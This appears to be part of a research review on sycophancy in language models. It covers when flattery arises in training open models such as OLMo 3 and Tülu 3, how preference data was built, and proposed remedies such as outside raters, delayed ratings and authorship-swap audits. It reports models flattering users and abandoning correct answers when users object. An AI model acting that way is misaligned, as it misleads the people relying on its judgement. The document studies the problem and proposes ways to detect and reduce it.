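
Social sycophancy had risen by 27 to 35 points by the time the models had learned from example answers. Preference training then changed it by at most 4 points. Agreement with opinions also rose mostly before preference training, except in OLMo 3, where the largest increase came afterwards, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. On the factual test, the models were most sycophantic when they had learned only from raw text.

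The averages can hide larger changes. One part of the social test uses posts by people whom a forum had blamed. During preference training, OLMo 3's answers to these posts became more likely to validate the writer's feelings (from 74% to 88%) and less likely to accept the writer's framing (from 88% to 71%). Similarly, Cheng and colleagues had found that raters in preference data favoured sympathy but not acceptance of the user's assumptions. Tülu 3's answers instead became slightly less validating.

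None of the three tests measures praise for a user's own work, so they can't show at which stage a model learns to praise weak stories.

### Preference data without human raters

The preference data for these models came from neither annotators nor users, so these results don't show that the two groups contribute little to sycophancy.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 made their data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, they took the favoured answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs, and a GPT model judged all of Tülu 3's. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's collection, partly with answers from the same two Qwen models.

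Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. They found that a model can become very sycophantic before preference training, and that preference training on data like this often adds little. But their results can't show how much annotators' or users' ratings would have added, or whether the two groups' ratings would have had different effects.

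Human ratings may also have influenced these models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that more advanced models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. If users' ratings had taught one of those advanced models to flatter, an open model could have learned flattery from its answers before starting preference training. The advanced models' training data isn't public, so nobody outside the companies can check this.

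One small comparison by Yang and colleagues did use human preferences, in the form of Reddit users' votes on replies to posts. Nearly all of these voters were outside raters, judging replies to someone else's post. The reply they preferred scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy in 52 to 53% of pairs, only slightly more often than chance. The measure is also imprecise. Some of the highest-scoring training data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were mathematical word problems, such as calculating what a Mr. Johnson will spend at a swimming pool, so the measure may also respond to cheerful wording or stories about named people, as well as flattery.

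### When preference training does raise sycophancy

For OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training. They took 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and had the user object, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

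The model didn't learn this directly from the favoured answers in the data. Only about 6% of answers, whether favoured or rejected, agreed with a view expressed in the prompt. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, that answer was favoured only 10.6% of the time. We would say that a human who made these choices disliked flattery.

Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. When users objected, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on pairs that favoured the larger model's answers seems to have taught OLMo 3 to copy that model's tendency to give in as well as its quality. When the researchers swapped the labels to favour the smaller model's answers, OLMo 3 gave in only 0.6% of the time.

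Deleting the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not remove the effect. Similarly, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs only slightly reduced sycophancy. The cause therefore seems to be spread thinly across the data, and reading individual comparisons wouldn't reveal it. This makes it risky to infer that raters liked flattery just because sycophancy increased during preference training.

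The results of the two OLMo 3 studies differ partly because the studies measured different behaviour. Yang and colleagues' simulated users named a specific wrong answer and sometimes backed it with an invented source, while most objections in Blank and colleagues' test named no alternative answer. In Yang and colleagues' test, the model already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training.

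In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only on raw text already gave weight to a claim placed next to a question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After training on example answers, models gave in to this objection more often. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give in less and OLMo 2 give in more, so its effect depended on the rest of the training recipe.

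Yao and colleagues also warn against judging sycophancy only by how often answers change. A model changes its answer when the user's influence outweighs its preference for its original answer. Later training strengthened these preferences, so some models changed their answers less often even though the user's claim influenced them as much as before. A developer could mistake this for a drop in sycophancy.

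The open models allow a cleaner test of how users' ratings affect a model than the GPT-4o update did. Researchers could take two copies of OLMo 3 from just before preference training and train both on the same pairs of answers, using the prompt owners' choices for one and outsiders' choices for the other. Any difference between the two models would then come from who rated the answers, because their earlier training and the answers themselves would be the same.

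## Ways of collecting ratings that reward less flattery

Developers can limit how much authors' desire for praise affects the training data by adding a second rater, asking different questions, waiting before asking, or changing the answers on offer. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people rating answers about themselves, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

### A second opinion from outsiders

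When a writer prefers one of two answers about their own story, the developer could show the story and both answers to an outsider, without revealing the writer's choice, and train only on the pairs where both people prefer the same answer.

In the invented training example, authors chose the admiring answer 62% of the time and outsiders 35%. If they choose independently, both pick the admiring answer in about 22% of pairs and the frank one in just over 24%. Keeping only the pairs where they agree lowers the admiring answer's share from 62% to about 47%, but the developer has to pay the outsiders and discard about 54% of the authors' ratings.

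Some of the discarded ratings would have been the most informative. If the author rejects the frank answer because it names the wrong speaker, an outsider who misses the mistake may prefer that answer, and the pair is discarded because they disagree. A third rater who has a note from the author could make it possible to keep some of these pairs. The whole remedy is still a proposal, since nobody seems to have tested it on flattery.

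Relying on outsiders needn't make an assistant cold. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had 200 people compare pairs of replies telling a stranger that they had behaved badly. AI models had rewritten one reply in each pair to engage more with the stranger's point of view without changing the verdict. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher and the rewritten AI replies 0.13 points higher. Even participants who thought the stranger was in the wrong preferred the rewrites. But because the verdict never differed within a pair, the experiment can't show whether outsiders would choose a frank answer over an admiring one.

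### Three questions instead of one

A thumbs-up combines how much someone enjoyed an answer with how good they think it is. The developer could instead ask owners separately whether an answer was pleasant, accurate and useful, and give the pleasantness rating little or no weight when training for honesty.

Naveed and Fain came close to testing this by collecting separate ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust. After statistical adjustment, the objective persona scored lower than the unmodified model by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. The gap was smallest for trust, as one would hope, but the margins of error overlap. People who disliked being contradicted seem to have marked the assistant down on every question. NeurIPS authors similarly rated hostile reviews lower, even for coverage.

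Owners may also fail to notice that an answer is flattering. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants found the approving and disapproving AIs equally objective. A news article from Stanford (2026) suggests this was because the approving AI rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. Asking owners separately about accuracy may therefore only measure the impression that the flattery created.

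Narrower questions might reward flattery less, but nobody has tested this. An author could mark any false statement about the story, which would catch the mistake about the speaker, and an editor could check the claim against the text. These questions would take longer to answer, and users already rate only a few percent of answers. Developers can also measure some kinds of usefulness without asking for ratings, as Naveed and Fain did when they had an AI grade people's emails.

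### Telling raters to aim for accuracy

The easiest remedy is to tell raters to aim for accuracy, which changes their goal. In Shen and colleagues' final experiment, people given this instruction stopped choosing flattering articles for a stranger.

Those participants had been trying to please someone else, which an instruction can correct fairly easily. Authors mostly think they already judge fairly, and telling them to care about accuracy could make them search the frank answer even harder for errors. A more specific instruction, such as finding one mistake or omission in each answer before choosing, would at least spread their attention evenly, though this is also untested for AI ratings.

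Instructions to flatter less can overcorrect or backfire, at least with language models. In *ELEPHANT*, the later conference paper on their benchmark, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to challenge the premise of a request for advice when appropriate. It went from accepting users' framing 34 percentage points more often than human respondents did to accepting it 58 points less often than they did. A similar instruction to validate feelings only when appropriate raised validation from 56 to 71 points above the human rate. Human raters may be better at deciding when praise is appropriate, but a guideline against rewarding flattery still leaves that decision to them.

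### Asking again once the user has acted

People who rate an answer later can consider what happened after the conversation. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with shopping. People asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. They then learned how their choice had turned out and rated their satisfaction again.

The researchers compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that included some hindsight. The first received a slightly higher immediate rating, 3.74, but satisfaction with it dropped sharply once people had hindsight. The second averaged 3.71 with hindsight, significantly higher than the first. This is good evidence that delayed ratings can change what a model learns, although the task didn't involve praise.

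A shopper soon finds out whether a product has the feature they wanted, while an author may wait months for a magazine's decision and learn little from it. Suppose magazines accept 2% of good stories and 0.5% of weak ones. A story with a 50% chance of being good would still have a 48% chance after five rejections. An author who blames the assistant for those rejections could be mistaking bad luck for bad advice.

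Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards a user's goals over days or weeks. They haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that such feedback is sparse and noisy and requires following people up. People who never come back leave no second rating, and the advice may have served them worst. Asking the author the next day, after they have reread the story, would lose fewer people but reveal less about the outcome.

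### Replacing "I" with "someone"

Rewriting a personal prompt in the third person changes the answers that raters see. The assistant may flatter the prompt's author less if the prompt no longer presents them as the user.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues rewrote their test prompts this way and gave them to 11 models. For advice requests and posts by people in the wrong, the table shows how many percentage points more often the models displayed a behaviour than human respondents did. For unsupported assumptions, the baseline is 50%. The last row gives the percentage of conflicts in which the models told each side that it wasn't in the wrong.

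| Prompts | Behaviour | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | Emotional validation | 50 | 40 |
| Requests for advice | Indirect language | 63 | 48 |
| Requests for advice | Accepting the framing | 28 | 25 |
| Posts by people in the wrong | Emotional validation | 50 | 38 |
| Posts by people in the wrong | Indirect language | 57 | 39 |
| Posts by people in the wrong | Accepting the framing | 34 | 44 |
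| Unsupported assumptions | Accepting the framing | 36 | 29 |
| Both sides of a conflict | Excusing both | 48 | 54 |

After the researchers rewrote the prompts, the models became less soothing, but they accepted more of the story told by people who had behaved badly. About half of that increase came from Gemini, which had challenged these writers more often than humans did when it was given the original prompts.

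The disguise often failed, since the models still used "you" at least four times in 93% of answers to requests for advice. Rewriting a post also doesn't add what its writer left out. For example, "He put a friend's divorce in a story" tells us no more about the friend's side than "I put a friend's divorce in a story" does.

Turning statements into questions may help more. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that three models were more sycophantic when a claim began with "I believe" than with "the user believes", and showed almost no sycophancy when the same content was phrased as a question. Having a model rephrase the user's statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, "I think my story is ready to send" could become "Is this story ready to send?" The study tested single replies to invented prompts,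 so the effect may be weaker in real conversations.

To collect ratings, a developer could generate one answer from the author's own prompt and another from the rewritten prompt, so the author would be more likely to have a frank answer to choose. Cheng, Yu and colleagues similarly suggest supplementing preference data with answers that are polite, truthful and good but not sycophantic, though they didn't test this. The rewritten prompt must keep what the author said about the story, such as that the narrator's flat voice is deliberate.

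### Preference training with an outside standard

Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested preference data based on other people's behaviour instead of the owner's taste. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They labelled the validating answer as better if the human reply to the prompt had validated the user, and the other answer as better if it hadn't. They had no human replies for unsupported assumptions, so there they always favoured the answer that challenged the user.

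Before training on the validation pairs, Llama-3-8B validated people asking for advice 59 points more often than humans did. Afterwards, it did so 12 points less often than humans on held-out prompts. For posts by people in the wrong, its score fell from 58 points above the human rate to 3 below. Training against indirect language also worked well, but after training against accepting the user's framing, the scores for that behaviour rose slightly on all three sets of prompts.

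A version trained on all three behaviours never excused both sides of a conflict, but it failed to give a usable verdict on 75% of the pairs. The researchers suspect that some of their models had overfitted to particular kinds of answer, so the score of zero is not evidence of better moral judgement.

An assistant's tendency to accept the user's framing is hard to change, perhaps partly because a good assistant usually should accept it. A worker who asks for a summary doesn't want a discussion of whether the article deserves one. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, 79% of favoured answers accepted the user's framing, against 60% of rejected ones. To discourage acceptance only when it is harmful, a developer needs raters who can recognise a false premise.

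The remedies had little effect on ratings of answer quality, but a reward model gave those ratings, so they can't show whether real users would mind the change.

### Scoring warmth apart from the verdict

These improvements in validation scores are hard to interpret because ELEPHANT counts sympathy as validation even in frank replies. Isley and colleagues had an AI model make Reddit comments more receptive without changing their verdicts. The verdicts stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored clearly higher for sycophancy when ELEPHANT's three measures were combined with a measure of positivity.

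In *FIGS*, researchers wrote pairs of equally warm replies with opposite conclusions, and ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged both. They also wrote replies to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's three measures, and most of these ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. A developer who used such scores as a training target could end up rewarding coldness.

*FIGS* uses simulated users who apply pressure over ten turns. It scores each conversation separately for sycophancy, where the assistant's judgements do not follow the evidence, and for failures of warmth, where it does not respond properly to the person. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of the relevant conversations and failed on warmth in 5.5%. Instructions to prioritise accuracy cut sycophancy to 7.4% but raised failures of warmth to 41.8%. With GPT-6 Astra, the same change cut sycophancy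 from 27.4% to 3.1% and raised failures of warmth from 0.9% to 15.5%.

A third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With these instructions, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9% and Astra's was 8.2%, and neither model was colder than it had been originally. The researchers had tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules, so these results are probably close to a best case.

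Forms for human raters could make the same separation, with one question on whether the answer acknowledged the author's nervousness and another on whether it judged the story correctly. With a single score, a rater can excuse a wrong judgement because it was kindly put, or penalise a kind tone because they suspect flattery. Separate scores would still be noisy. People applying the *FIGS* rules agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of about 0.6 on both scales.

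### An audit that changes only the author

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers behind the experiments on conflicts proposed testing models for sycophancy before release. The most direct test for flattery about work would be to give an assistant the same piece twice and change only who claims to have written it.

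Naveed and Fain tested the words "I wrote" in this way, using arguments, poems and mathematical work. Adding "I did not write" instead made feedback more positive in 45.6% of the comparisons that showed a difference, which is close to an even split. But the test measured how positive the feedback was, so more positive feedback could have been the same verdict in warmer words.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, scored each response's verdict separately from its tone. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, first as a stranger's account and then as the user's own message. Among the posts where a model had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, Claude withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% and Llama in 46.3%. Shifts in the opposite direction were rare. But only the stranger version asked for a comment,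 so models may sometimes have withheld a verdict because nobody requested it.

An audit with short stories should ask the same question twice about each story, in separate conversations. One prompt would begin "I wrote this story" and the other "Somebody else wrote this story", and both would ask whether it is ready to send to a magazine. A grader who can't see the opening sentence would record the answer's verdict, the faults it mentions and, separately, how warm it is.

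Only stories whose verdict changes help to detect a bias. If b is the number of stories that the assistant criticises for a stranger but approves for the author, and c is the number that change the other way, McNemar's test uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 would be unlikely if authorship made no difference. The table shows roughly how many weak stories an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias.

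| Verdict kinder to the author | Verdict harsher to the author | Weak stories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 42 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |

The audit must also include good stories, because otherwise an assistant that tells everyone to revise would pass. Furtmann and Gerard (2026) found in *Beyond Sycophancy* that models reviewing research methods sections almost never gave false reassurance but often recommended revising sound text. The results differed between a company's consumer product and its developer interface, so an audit should test the version people use.

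An audit for flattery should also vary the wording of its questions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7.1, 1.4 or 17.0 points, depending on which neutral question served as the comparison. But when the user said they had already settled on a name, agreement rose by 24 points. A model could therefore pass an audit that always used the same sentence and still flatter authors who worded their question differently.

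The audit would need 2,480 answers to cover 155 weak stories and 155 good ones, with two claims of authorship for each story and four wordings of each claim. The four wordings make the result less dependent on one phrase, but they don't count as four independent stories.

Developers could run the same test on a reward model by keeping the story and both answers fixed and changing only the claim of authorship. If "I wrote this story" raises the admiring answer's score relative to the other's, the reward model favours flattering people about their own work, and it may have learned this from ratings. No published study has tested this proposed use of the audit either.

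### How steady one person's ratings are

People who rate answers to their own questions may rate the same pair differently on another day, even if they don't want praise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this with 87 participants, who took questions from their ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that didn't.

Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because so few people took part. The study also didn't measure how consistent outsiders would have been.

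If each rating matches a person's usual preference with probability p, two ratings agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, ignoring ties and differences between questions. The majority of three separate ratings would then match the usual preference about 90% of the time.

Collecting each rating two or three times reduces the effects of mood and inattention, but it costs two or three times as much and doesn't remove a steady wish for praise. The researchers kept only strong preferences when they trained and tested their model. If authors love praise but only mildly prefer good criticism, this filter will delete more votes for frank answers than for flattering ones.

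### The charge of paternalism

Discounting users' ratings can look paternalistic. An adult who asks for feedback on their own story has decided what kind of help they want, and a developer who overrules them replaces their judgement with its own. Discounting the ratings may also lose information that only the users have.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives this second complaint some support. An AI judge that could read participants' stored personal information predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, while a model trained on participants' ratings was right 72.8% of the time. The study wasn't about flattery, though, so some of the preferences the judge missed could have been preferences for praise.

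Developers could record a person's preference for an answer separately from their interest in the truth. If a writer reports that the frank answer about their story named the wrong speaker, developers should give that report full weight, because they can check it against the text. They can use the writer's enjoyment of the admiring answer to shape the assistant's tone. They don't have to use either one to decide whether the assistant calls a weak story ready.

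This reply is weaker if people can't keep the two apart, and the ratings of respect and trust suggest they can't. Asking writers what they want before they see any answer might help. Someone who says "I want to know why an editor might reject this" has stated an interest in the truth before any praise could influence them. Anderson and colleagues propose a related optional mode in which users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to justify its disagreement, and users could overrule it.

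Some authors will ask for encouragement, and an assistant can praise the imagery and urge them to keep writing without claiming that the ending works. When they ask for approval of their conduct, the assistant will find it harder to give on their word alone. The friend whose divorce is in the story also has an interest in the answer, and the author's ratings don't reflect that interest.
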